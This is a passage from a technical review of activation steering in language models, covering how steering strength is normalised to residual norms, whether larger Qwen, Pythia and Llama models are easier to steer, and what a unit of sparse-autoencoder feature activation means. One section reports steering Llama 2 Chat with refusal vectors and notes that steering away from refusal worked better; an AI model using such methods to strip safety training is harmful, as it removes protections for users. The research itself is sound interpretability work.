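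Outliers also occur within a single activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a few "massive" entries can dominate the norm while staying roughly constant across inputs. If an activation has norm 100 and one constant entry of 90, the other entries have a combined norm of 43.6. A push of 20 that avoids the large entry is then 0.2 of the full norm but 0.46 of the norm of the part that varies between inputs. The full norm is still the right denominator for measuring the change in the next layer's input, because the normalization includes the large entry, but it understates the push relative to the part of the activation that distinguishes one input from another.

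### Two measurements of variation within a layer

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ran 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, through eight models and recorded the activation norm at the last token. After the first three layers, the norm's coefficient of variation never exceeded 8.5% in their four main models or 14.6% in any of the eight. They conclude that activations at one layer are similar enough in length to treat as points on a sphere. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the same kind of variation but conclude that the norm is not negligible in every model.

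Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the spread was 479% over all prompt tokens in one study and at most 3.4% at the last token in the other. Pooling all prompt tokens mixes the first token with the rest, while measuring only the last token excludes the first.

Both studies also measured last tokens from TruthfulQA. For Llama 3.1 8B, Aparin and Gaintseva found a spread of 6.0%, within the range of 1.7% to 8.0% that Dalili and colleagues found across the later layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Aparin and Gaintseva found 7.3%, but Dalili and colleagues found at most 3.4%. One possible reason for the difference is that Aparin and Gaintseva used the last token of a prompt, whereas Dalili and colleagues used the last token of a question with an answer attached.

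The results for Gemma are harder to explain. Aparin and Gaintseva found a spread of 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it on TruthfulQA, but Dalili and colleagues found only 5% to 13% for Gemma-2-2B. Both studies used last tokens, so pooling can't explain the difference. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's extra normalization causes the large spread, but the smaller model has it too. Model size, instruction tuning or the difference in text could be responsible, but neither study measured both models.

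Activation norms should vary little if the entries of a long vector vary independently, because their fluctuations largely cancel in the norm. The coefficient of variation then shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* fits an exponent of −0.50 ± 0.18 to its models, consistent with this prediction. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's last prompt tokens show a spread of 8%, which is still small but much larger than the 1.1% or so that 4,096 independent, normally distributed entries would give.

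### What "a fraction of the residual norm" leaves open

When a paper reports steering at half the residual norm, the added vector could have several different sizes. The figures from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct show how much the size can vary. The last column gives the steering strength for an ordinary token with a norm of 830.

| Denominator | Push at a reported dose of 0.5 | Actual dose for an ordinary token |
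|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompt tokens (1,577) | 789 | 0.95 |
| Mean over generated tokens (about 840) | 420 | 0.51 |
| Median over the hypothetical 30-token prompt (830) | 415 | 0.50 |
| Each token's own norm | 415 for an ordinary token, about 11,600 for the huge one | 0.50 |

Using the mean over prompt tokens almost doubles the actual dose. A researcher can avoid this by leaving out the first token or by using the median, which works wherever the outliers are. If the intervention applies only to generated tokens, their norms are the natural reference.

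The choice of text also affects activation size, particularly for Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the spread in activation size at Gemma-2-9B-it's last prompt token ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. An average from one collection may therefore poorly predict activation size for individual prompts in another.

The average norm of a set of activations is generally larger than the norm of their average, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, two perpendicular activations of norm 10 have an average norm of 10, but their average has a norm of 7.1.

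### A constant push or a constant fraction

Rescaling the push at every token avoids having to choose an average. Xenos and colleagues use this rule for all the additive methods they compare on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and α is the relative dose, which they test from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At α = 1, a push at right angles to the activation turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, whatever its original norm. They argue that a constant push could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and would not transfer between their three models. Setting one constant push per layer from that layer's average norm would also address this problem, so the two approaches differ in how they treat tokens within a layer.

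For generated tokens in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, that difference is usually small. With a spread of 12.5%, a constant push of half the average norm is a dose of 0.44 for a token one standard deviation above the mean and 0.57 for a token one standard deviation below it. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the spread is 89.6%, the same push would be a dose of 0.26 for a token one standard deviation above the mean.

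The rules differ most at the first tokens, whose activations are huge. In the hypothetical Qwen prompt, adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the activation turns an ordinary token's activation by about 50 degrees and the huge one by only 2.5. Turning the huge one by 50 degrees would require a vector of length 28,000. If later positions depend on that token as an attention sink, such a large change could disrupt the whole text. Steering only the generated tokens avoids this risk.

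The way transformer layers work is also an argument for a constant push. Normalization removes the length of a token's activation from a layer's input. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out, a layer can therefore match the norm of the stream only on average, and its output is relatively small for tokens with unusually large norms. A constant push is also relatively small for these tokens, so its size relative to what later layers typically add is similar across tokens. A push proportional to each token's norm makes up the same share of the next layer's input for every token, but on a token with a large norm it may be far larger than anything later layers add. Xenos and colleagues write that their α "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model", which is true of the length ratio where they add the vector but not necessarily of its effect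 in later layers.

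## Qwen3: a growth in steerability that depended on how it was measured

Researchers disagree about whether larger language models are easier or harder to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that the effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold from the smallest to the largest of five models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect shrank as models got larger. Wu and colleagues found that, within a single model family, the effect could appear to grow, collapse or follow no clear trend, depending on how they measured it.

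### A steady rise from 0.6B to 14B

Wu and colleagues used Qwen3, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose the base versions, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, they computed a difference of means from three to eight sentences about it and ten neutral sentences. Some of the concept sentences didn't name the concept they described.

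They first followed a common recipe, leaving each vector at its original length, using the same coefficient and relative depth in every model, and measuring the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew with every increase in model size, as it would if steerability emerged in larger models.

However, the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, so some models were steered more than twice as strongly as others, relative to that norm. The paper's methods section justifies normalization on the grounds that the residual norm grows with model size, but across the Qwen3 models the norm, the vector's length and their ratio all rose between some sizes and fell between others.

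The uneven dose makes the rise hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain it. If the dose had been driving the effect, the curve should have gone up and down with it instead of climbing steadily.

Measuring the effect by probability may have mattered more. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 7.4 in two models. If the token starts at 0.1% in the first model and 10% in the second, it rises to 0.7% in the first and 45% in the second. The rise in probability is about 60 times as large in the second model, even though the odds changed by the same factor. A rise in the probability of "Paris" also doesn't show that the model moved toward Paris in particular, since steering might have made every city more likely.

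### The corrected protocol

Wu and colleagues then scaled each vector to length 1 and set the strength as a relative dose. They also replaced the first-token probability with a contrast, log p(target) − log p(control). For Paris, the target words were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", and the control was a matched concept, Tokyo, so steering that makes all cities ten times as likely leaves the contrast unchanged. They scored the words after six neutral prompts, such as one asking for a favorite.

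A concept passed if its own direction raised the contrast, the control's direction lowered it, and random directions did not raise it. The researchers use the average size of the contrast as their main measure because the pass rate depends on which layers and strengths they try.

To choose the layer and dose, the researchers tested 24 concepts at 15 operating points, combining layers at 40%, 60% and 80% of the model's depth with relative doses of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They split the concepts into four groups, found the operating point with the largest average effect on three groups, and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this until every group had been the test group, so they never scored a concept at an operating point chosen using that concept's own results.

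### One relative dose, five different results

For comparison, they also tested a hand-picked operating point, two-thirds of the way through the model at a relative dose of 1.

| Model | Pass rate at the fixed point | Pass rate at the selected point | Average effect at the selected point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 71% | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 100% | +17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 79% | +6.9 |
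| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 79% | +13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 75% | +13.1 |

The results at the fixed operating point suggest that steering mostly stops working in models above 1.7B parameters, although every model was steered at the same relative strength. Normalizing steering strength was therefore not enough to make a single operating point comparable across models.

All five models did best at 80% of their depth, so the hand-picked layer was too shallow for all of them. In each model the effect rose with the dose, peaked and then fell, but the best dose varied between models. Wu and colleagues attribute the erratic results mainly to the layer. But a layer that is equally wrong for every model doesn't by itself explain why 1.7B did so well and 4B so badly. The models presumably also differ in how much steering at the wrong layer weakens the effect.

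Some of the scatter may be noise. The fixed-point test seems to have used the study's initial set of eight concepts, so a single concept would change the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers warn against comparing the two columns of pass rates point by point.

The model may also be unable to write usable text at the selected settings. In an example on Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris direction at a relative dose of 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and left it fluent, but at 0.35 the text collapsed into "Parisian Parisian Parisian". The lowest dose in the Qwen3 search was 0.25, and the search scored settings only on the contrast between target and control words. The selected settings therefore show how far steering can shift the model's preference for certain words.

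### How much the flat trend rules out

At the selected points, the effect was significantly above zero in all five models. It increased by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so the trend is not significant, but a moderate rise remains possible. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so a slope at the top of the interval would add about 3.3, roughly a third of the smallest model's effect. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

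Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. The researchers calculated it by resampling only concepts, so it doesn't account for the choice of models. The five models come from separate training runs, and the effect fell from 17.2 to 6.9 between the 1.7B and 4B models. A regression that treats each model's average in the table as one observation gives nearly the same slope, about +0.30, but an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3.

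Adding Qwen3-32B alone, with its effect of +4.9, would make the slope negative, at about −0.7. Wu and colleagues leave it out of the trend because they searched only two layers and three doses for their larger models and might have missed the best setting. They use those models, which go up to 72B, only to show that steering still works at that size.

The effect also depended heavily on the kind of concept. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged +20.4 for objects and +7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom. A study with a different mix of concepts could therefore report a much larger or smaller effect for the same model.

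### Units, readout and operating point together

To find out what had produced the original rise, Wu and colleagues separately varied the units (raw or normalized) and the operating point (fixed or selected). None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed point, and +0.31 (interval −2.87 to +4.05) with normalized units and a selected point. The other two slopes were similarly flat.

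The growth therefore came from combining raw units, a fixed operating point and first-token probability, not from raw units alone. The researchers conclude that correcting any one of the three removes it.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. All four combinations used the corrected contrast, so they show that changing the readout was enough to make the trend non-significant. They don't show whether correcting only the units, or only the operating point, would have had the same effect with first-token probability. The result for raw units at a fixed point is also close to significant, since its interval only just includes zero.

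The interval for the fully corrected combination is about eight times as wide as the interval from the main analysis, which used the same models, number of concepts and corrections. The paper attributes the difference to using three prompts per concept instead of six. But halving the number of independent prompts should make an interval at most about 1.4 times as wide, so something else probably differed between the two analyses.

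### Two other reports of growth

Wu and colleagues write that the steering literature doesn't claim that steerability emerges with scale, but Billa had reported growth a few months earlier. He steered five models of different sizes from the Pythia research family by adding a raw difference of means, and measured the change in one token's probability. Averaged over 23 concepts, the probability rose by 1.1 percentage points at 160 million parameters, 3.8 at 410 million, 2.2 at 1 billion, 3.0 at 2.8 billion and 3.7 at 6.9 billion. The 3.4-fold growth depends entirely on the smallest model, because there is no overall growth from 410 million parameters upward.

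Billa's results on Gemma-2-2B show that raw pushes can differ greatly in size even within one model. In a sample of ten concept families, vector lengths ranged from 2.4 to 149. Across 27 families, length had a rank correlation of 0.96 with off-target KL, so longer vectors almost always disturbed unrelated prompts more.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used instruction-tuned versions of the same five Qwen3 sizes in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They steered each model to call a different tool, such as a news service instead of a weather service, by adding 0.7 times the raw difference between the two tools' average activations at the last layer. The share of tool pairs that switched rose with model size, from 45% at 0.6B through 69%, 71% and 77% to 78% at 14B.

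The raw coefficient is easier to defend here, because 0.7 covers 70% of the gap between two tools in every model, whatever the size of its activations. The readout is more of a problem, because steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the answer, and four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get". At most 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%, could therefore switch. The 8B and 14B models were almost at that ceiling, so the test can't show whether steerability was still growing. Most of the rise comes between 0.6B and 1.7B. The uncertainty grows to about 20 points either way when the researchers resample the target tools.

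### Llama 2: weaker steering in larger models

Ali and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They followed the CAA method of Panickssery and colleagues, using multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at each layer in turn and measured how much this changed how often the model chose the refusal answer.

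They rescaled each layer's vector to length D, the average length of the individual differences between refusing and complying answers. This undoes the shortening caused by averaging those differences, so each model received a push as long as its own typical difference. The unit is reasonable, but it isn't a fraction of the residual norm.

They fitted the largest effect y in each model to its size x in billions of parameters:

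y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline happens between 7B and 13B, and the more than fivefold increase in size from 13B to 70B barely changes the value. The formula has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three models, so a good fit is weak evidence for an exponential law.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. As with the earlier CAA results, a smaller relative dose in larger models could produce the same decline. If the ratio of D to the residual norm was the same in all three Llama 2 models, the decline would remain when plotted against relative dose. The paper gives no residual norms, so readers can't check this ratio.

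The effect of steering also depends on how the model behaves without it. Panickssery and colleagues found that the 13B model's average probability of giving the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with a multiplier of 1, and 0.56 with a multiplier of −1. A model that already refuses most requests has little room to refuse more, whatever the steering strength. Ali and colleagues likewise found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes, and they suspect that safety training had left more room for change in that direction.

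### Llama 3: a similar curve, stretched

Testing a range of steering strengths can show whether a model resists steering or only needs a larger coefficient. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested coefficients from −10 to 10 on Llama 3 8B and 70B and averaged the results over several behaviors. Steering increased the intended behavior at coefficients between 0 and 2 on the 8B model and between 0 and 6 on the 70B model. The peak effect was the same for both, and they describe the larger model's curve as a "horizontally scaled version" of the smaller one's.

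A change of unit also stretches a curve's horizontal axis without changing its height. If Llama 2 behaves like Llama 3, a proper search over strengths probably wouldn't support the conclusion that larger models are less steerable, but it might support the more modest claim that they need larger coefficients. Hao and colleagues don't report residual norms either, and they leave the best ratio of vector norm to residual norm as a question for future work. The 70B model may need a higher ratio, or it may only need a larger coefficient to reach the same ratio.

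One result doesn't fit the explanation that the larger model just receives a weaker push. With vectors built from 34 or more examples and a coefficient of 2, the 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 8%, while the 8B model's rose by about 3%. A weaker push should have made the larger model lose less.

### Matching models by effect

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set the steering strength separately for each feature instead of using a common coefficient. They steered five Llama and Gemma models with SAE features unrelated to the question, such as a feature for body positions during a question about probability. They adjusted each feature's strength until the model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average, as graded by another language model.

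At these matched strengths, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Weaker steering of the largest model probably doesn't explain the difference, since the strengths were set to harm the first attempt about equally. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is size, architecture or training. They also steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%.

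They then gave every feature in the 70B model the same strength. Even at the best shared strength, the rate of successful self-correction was only 1.0%, because a strength that suited some features was too weak for others and produced gibberish for still others.

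## Sparse autoencoders: what one unit of feature activation means

One unit of feature activation can add vectors of different lengths in different SAEs, depending on how the people who trained each SAE scaled its inputs and decoder vectors. An activation of 10 may add a vector of length 10 with one SAE and length 40 with another.

### Why a feature activation has no fixed size

An SAE's first feature, with activation f₁ and decoder vector d₁, contributes f₁d₁ to the reconstruction. For any positive number c,

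(c · f₁)(d₁ / c) = f₁d₁,

so multiplying the activation by c and dividing the decoder vector by c changes nothing.

In the simplest kind of SAE, the encoder computes f₁ = ReLU(w₁·x + β₁), where w₁ is a learned vector, β₁ is a learned constant (the encoder bias) and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Multiplying w₁ and β₁ by a positive constant c multiplies f₁ by c for every input, and dividing the decoder vector d₁ by c then keeps every reconstruction the same. With c = 100, a feature activation of 3 in the original SAE becomes 300 in the rescaled one. The activation therefore has no absolute size until someone fixes the decoder norm ‖d₁‖. Rescaling doesn't change the product f₁‖d₁‖, which is the length of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

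A second factor comes from the inputs. Trainers usually divide the model's raw activations by a constant C before the SAE sees them, and they have to multiply the reconstruction by C to get back to the residual stream. Changing a feature's activation by Δf therefore moves the residual stream by

C · ‖d‖ · Δf.

If a researcher adds a decoder vector from such an SAE to the raw residual stream without applying the factor C, the added vector has the wrong length. Other SAEs scale each token's activation to a fixed length, so C varies from token to token, as does the length in the raw residual stream that one unit of feature activation represents.

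### How trainers fix the decoder norm

Many SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the feature activations to the reconstruction error so that few features are active at once. If the decoder norm is unconstrained, training can lower this penalty without making the activations sparser. For example, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

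One remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length 1, as *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) still does for its ReLU SAEs. Templeton and colleagues leave the norm free and penalize f‖d‖ instead of f, so shrinking f and lengthening d to match doesn't reduce the penalty. They call this product the "feature activation" and use the decoder vector scaled to length 1 as the direction. In their papers and plots, one unit therefore always means a length of 1 in the scaled activations, whatever the stored decoder norm.

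TopK SAEs, introduced in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), have no L1 penalty. They keep the K largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero. The decoder norm still matters, because a feature with a shorter decoder vector needs a larger activation to make the same contribution, which makes it more likely to be in the top K. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes the standard recipe as resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training batch. For its own SAEs, it chooses the top K by the size of each feature's contribution (activation times decoder norm), so rescaling a feature doesn't change which ones are kept.

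Researchers have not settled on one decoder norm. The Gemma-2-2B training recipes in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use target decoder norms of 4, 1.5 and 0.75 for three dictionary sizes, from smallest to largest. Without rescaling, one unit of feature activation would add a vector more than five times as long in the smallest dictionary as in the largest. The paper avoids this by multiplying the activations by the decoder norm at readout, much as Templeton and colleagues do.

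### Input scaling in the published families

In the table, D is the number of entries in the residual stream vector, and R is the root-mean-square residual norm at the layer (the square root of the average squared norm). The last column gives the relative dose of one unit of feature activation.

| SAEs | Scale of the training inputs | Decoder norm | Inputs to the finished SAE | One unit as a relative dose |
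|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (ReLU) | Mean squared norm of D | Free, but part of the feature activation | Scaled | 1/√D |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | Mean squared norm of 1 | 1 | Raw | 1/R |
| Gemma Scope 2 (JumpReLU) | Mean squared norm of 1 | 1 | Raw | 1/R |
| Llama Scope (TopK, later JumpReLU) | Norm of √D | 1 after processing | Raw | 1/R |

Under Anthropic's convention, a typical scaled activation has a length of √D at every layer, where D is its number of entries. One unit is therefore the same fraction of a typical activation's length throughout a model. That fraction is smaller in wider models, falling from 1.6% at 4,096 entries to 0.8% at 16,384. Templeton and colleagues also note that their penalty coefficient of 5 is only meaningful together with their input scaling. Outsiders can't convert the strengths they report into lengths, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary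 and certain plots omit the units.

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, counting one per layer, site and width. Raw activation norms varied by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they divided each set of activations by its own constant C to make the same training settings work everywhere. They left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so an activation with an unusually large norm at the start token could not inflate C.

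They then rewrote the trained SAEs to accept raw activations. During training, the encoder computes

f = JumpReLU_θ(W(x_raw/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

where W is the encoder matrix, b_dec and b_enc are the decoder and encoder biases, and JumpReLU_θ sets every value below the feature's threshold θ to zero. Multiplying the contents of the bracket and the threshold by C removes the division and makes every feature activation C times as large. The decoder vectors keep their length of 1. Lieberum and colleagues could equally have left the activations alone and made the decoder vectors C times as long. Because they chose the first option, one unit of a released Gemma Scope feature is a push of length 1 in the raw residual stream.

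At the mean norm of 772 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found for Gemma-2-2B-it, that unit would be a relative dose of only about 0.13%. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so under Anthropic's convention one unit would be 1/48 of the norm, or 2.1%. A feature activation of 50 would be about 6% of the norm in the first case and slightly more than the entire norm in the second.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the same scaling and decoder norm for the SAEs they trained on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained multi-layer versions, in which one feature writes to several layers, and scaled each layer's activations separately. The same activation value can therefore correspond to a different length at each layer.

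*Llama Scope* describes a similar conversion. After training the SAEs on inputs scaled to a norm of 64, it rescales them to accept Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations, gives the decoder vectors a length of 1 and replaces top-K selection with a threshold. But Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured 300 Llama Scope features and found that their decoder norms had a coefficient of variation of 26%. The files Duan loaded, or the software that loaded them, may not have matched the processed version that *Llama Scope* describes.

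The discrepancy affects the results because Duan steered every feature by adding 1.0 times its decoder vector. The vector added for a feature whose norm was one standard deviation above the mean was about 1.7 times as long as the vector added for a feature one standard deviation below it. Features with longer decoder vectors changed the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the other three models, Duan found that decoder norms did not vary within any one SAE.

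### One direction in two autoencoders

Suppose a model's residual stream has 2,500 entries and a root-mean-square norm of 200. At some token, the stream includes a vector of length 30 along a concept's direction. Two SAEs have each learned that direction exactly and measure it without error.

The first SAE follows Anthropic's convention. Its inputs should have a typical norm of √2,500 = 50, so C is 4, and the concept has length 7.5 in the scaled activations. If the stored decoder vector has length 0.5, the encoder outputs 15. The second SAE follows Gemma Scope, so C is 200. The concept's activation is 0.15 during training and 30 after the conversion to raw inputs.

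| Version of the SAE | Feature activation | Decoder norm | C | Length in the residual stream | Push from an activation of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE, as stored | 15 | 0.5 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| First SAE, Anthropic's definition | 7.5 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| Second SAE, during training | 0.15 | 1 | 200 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Second SAE, as released | 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 10 |

Two teams could report strengths of 7.5 and 30 for the same intervention, or both report 10 for interventions that differ in size by a factor of four. In the third version, a mix-up could produce a push of 2,000, which is ten times the residual norm. Dividing each strength by the feature's maximum activation would cancel these scale factors, because the maximum is in the same units.

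### What ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK do to the number

Adding a decoder vector to the residual stream doesn't involve the encoder, so for a given vector and the length added, the addition is the same whether the vector came from a ReLU or a TopK SAE. The architecture affects the strength when a researcher uses the encoder's output to clamp a feature or to find its maximum activation.

An L1 penalty makes that output too small. Consider a feature with decoder norm 1 that is truly present in the amount a and is at right angles to the other features. Its share of the training loss is

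(a − f)² + λf,

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With the coefficient of 5 that Templeton and colleagues used, the feature would lose 2.5 units. A true amount of 25 would give an activation of 22.5, an amount of 5 would give 2.5, and anything below 2.5 would give zero. Real features overlap, and one encoder has to serve every text, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does show that weak activations lose a larger share than strong ones, and no single correction factor can undo that.

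*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested for shrinkage by keeping each SAE's decoder fixed and searching for the non-negative activations that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the search raised the activations on average. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and went equally in both directions. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two designs, so ReLU SAEs have other weaknesses too. Avoiding shrinkage is still a reason to choose TopK, and it is the reason given in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), an SAE study of reasoning in language models.

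JumpReLU avoids this kind of shrinkage because it leaves values above the threshold unchanged, but a feature activation of zero no longer means that the feature is absent. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 8 and a researcher clamps it to 20. Clamping adds 11.9 at a token where the encoder computes 8.1 before the threshold, but it adds the full 20 at a token where the encoder computes 7.9, because the feature's activation there is zero. A difference of 0.2 between the tokens therefore changes the amount added by 8.1. If the researcher adds the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards, as Templeton and colleagues do, the 7.9 is still in the residual stream and the second token ends up with 27.9. Each feature has its own threshold, so these jumps occur at different values for different features.

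In a TopK SAE, the cutoff for a feature to be active depends on the other features. With K = 2 and encoder outputs of 10, 8 and 7, the third feature has an activation of zero. In another sentence where the second feature is absent, the third has an activation of 7, although the amount of it in the residual stream hasn't changed. Clamping the third feature to 20 would add 20 in the first sentence and 13 in the second. *Llama Scope* removes this dependence by applying fixed thresholds after training.

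### Dictionary size and sparsity

Two SAEs trained on the same layer may represent a concept differently, even with all the scale factors settled. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for popular tourist attractions in their SAE with 1 million features. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. In their SAE with 34 million features, they found a feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. The tourist attraction feature's maximum activation may come from a text about Paris, so it isn't a natural measure of how much "bridge" to add.

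Splitting a concept across features can also lower a feature's maximum. Suppose a small dictionary represents a concept with one feature that reaches a length of 30. A larger dictionary might represent the same vector with two features at right angles, with lengths of 24 and 18 (24² + 18² = 30²). Steering with the first of these at its maximum adds a vector of length 24 instead of 30, about 37 degrees away from the original direction.

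The number of features active at once also affects what one unit of activation means. McDougall and colleagues offer SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features, trained to have around 10, 50 or 150 active per token. The first Gemma Scope release has more than 2,000 SAEs, with several sparsity levels for each layer. "Feature 4888 at an activation of 95" doesn't identify an intervention unless the paper also gives the dictionary size and sparsity level.

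Duan tries to predict a feature's side effects before anyone steers with it, from properties such as how similar its decoder vector is to others. To test the effect of dictionary size alone, Duan replaced Llama Scope SAEs of 32,000 features with ones of 128,000. The predictions still beat simpler ones based on how often a feature fires, by 0.42 in rank correlation compared with 0.45 for the smaller dictionary. But they became less reliable for picking out features that steer cleanly.

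### Why an encoder can't convert a steering vector

A difference-of-means vector has no strength in feature units, and running it through an SAE's encoder to get one gives a misleading result. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They then ran this vector and a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 14.

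| Feature | Steering vector | Vector of zeros | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

A vector of zeros adds nothing to the model, yet the sparse autoencoder gives it an activation of 89 on feature 4888. Nearly all of that feature's activation for the steering vector therefore comes from the encoder bias. Of the steering vector's top five features, only feature 12695 was missing from the top five for the zeros. At least 11.9 of its 22.64 activation must come from the steering vector, because the fifth-highest activation for the zeros was 10.74.

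The bias is so large because ordinary activations have a component that is present whatever the text and points strongly against feature 4888. The SAE has learned a positive bias that cancels this component, so the feature is usually close to zero. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks the component, so the bias has nothing to cancel.

Lengthening the steering vector doesn't help. By the encoder's formula, making it ten times as long would raise feature 4888's activation by only 57%, to about 89 + 60 = 149. Mayne and colleagues confirm that a steering vector scaled to the length of a normal activation is still unlike the SAE's training data, because scaling can't restore the missing component.

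Subtracting the result for the zeros, as in the last column, removes the bias, but the SAE still cannot represent how a steering vector weakens some features, because its activations cannot be negative. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behavior. The encoder gives such features an activation of zero when it is applied to the steering vector, and it can activate the wrong features instead. For example, feature 14004 was active on the prompts without the behavior, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 has nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004 (a cosine of −0.82), so the encoder activated it, although it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

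Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The SAE then receives only normal activations, the biases cancel for features active in both, and the differences can be negative. However, the SAE makes reconstruction errors twice. They left testing this method to later work.

### Steering with different architectures

Duan's main experiment used a coefficient of 1.0 on four models with three kinds of SAE: ReLU on GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, and TopK on Llama-3.1-8B. Side effects were hardest to predict on Gemma, where the predictions beat the frequency baseline by 0.19 in rank correlation, compared with 0.39 to 0.45 on the other models.

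Steering may also have been much weaker on Gemma than on Llama, relative to the residual norm. If the norms at Duan's layers were similar to those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a few layers later, a vector of length 1 was roughly 0.1% of the norm on Gemma and 3% on Llama. Duan notes that most of the experiment used a single strength, and that it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the SAE because each model had its own type of SAE. The difference in relative strength is a third possible explanation.

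Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training every architecture on every model. Their 90 SAEs cover three models, six sparsity levels and five architectures. The architectures are ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens) and Gated SAEs (in which a separate part of the encoder determines whether a feature fires). All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and decoder vectors of length 1.

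They steered by adding the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by the feature's maximum activation and a factor α. For each feature they tried six values of α on five instructions, then tested the best one on five others. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. This design avoids most of the unit problems, because the decoder norms are equal and a larger α can compensate if an L1 penalty has somewhat lowered a feature's maximum.

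In the table, the first number is the average score for a sample of features. The second is the score for only those features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token.

| Architecture | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.142 → 0.280 | 0.183 → 0.364 | 0.140 → 0.393 |
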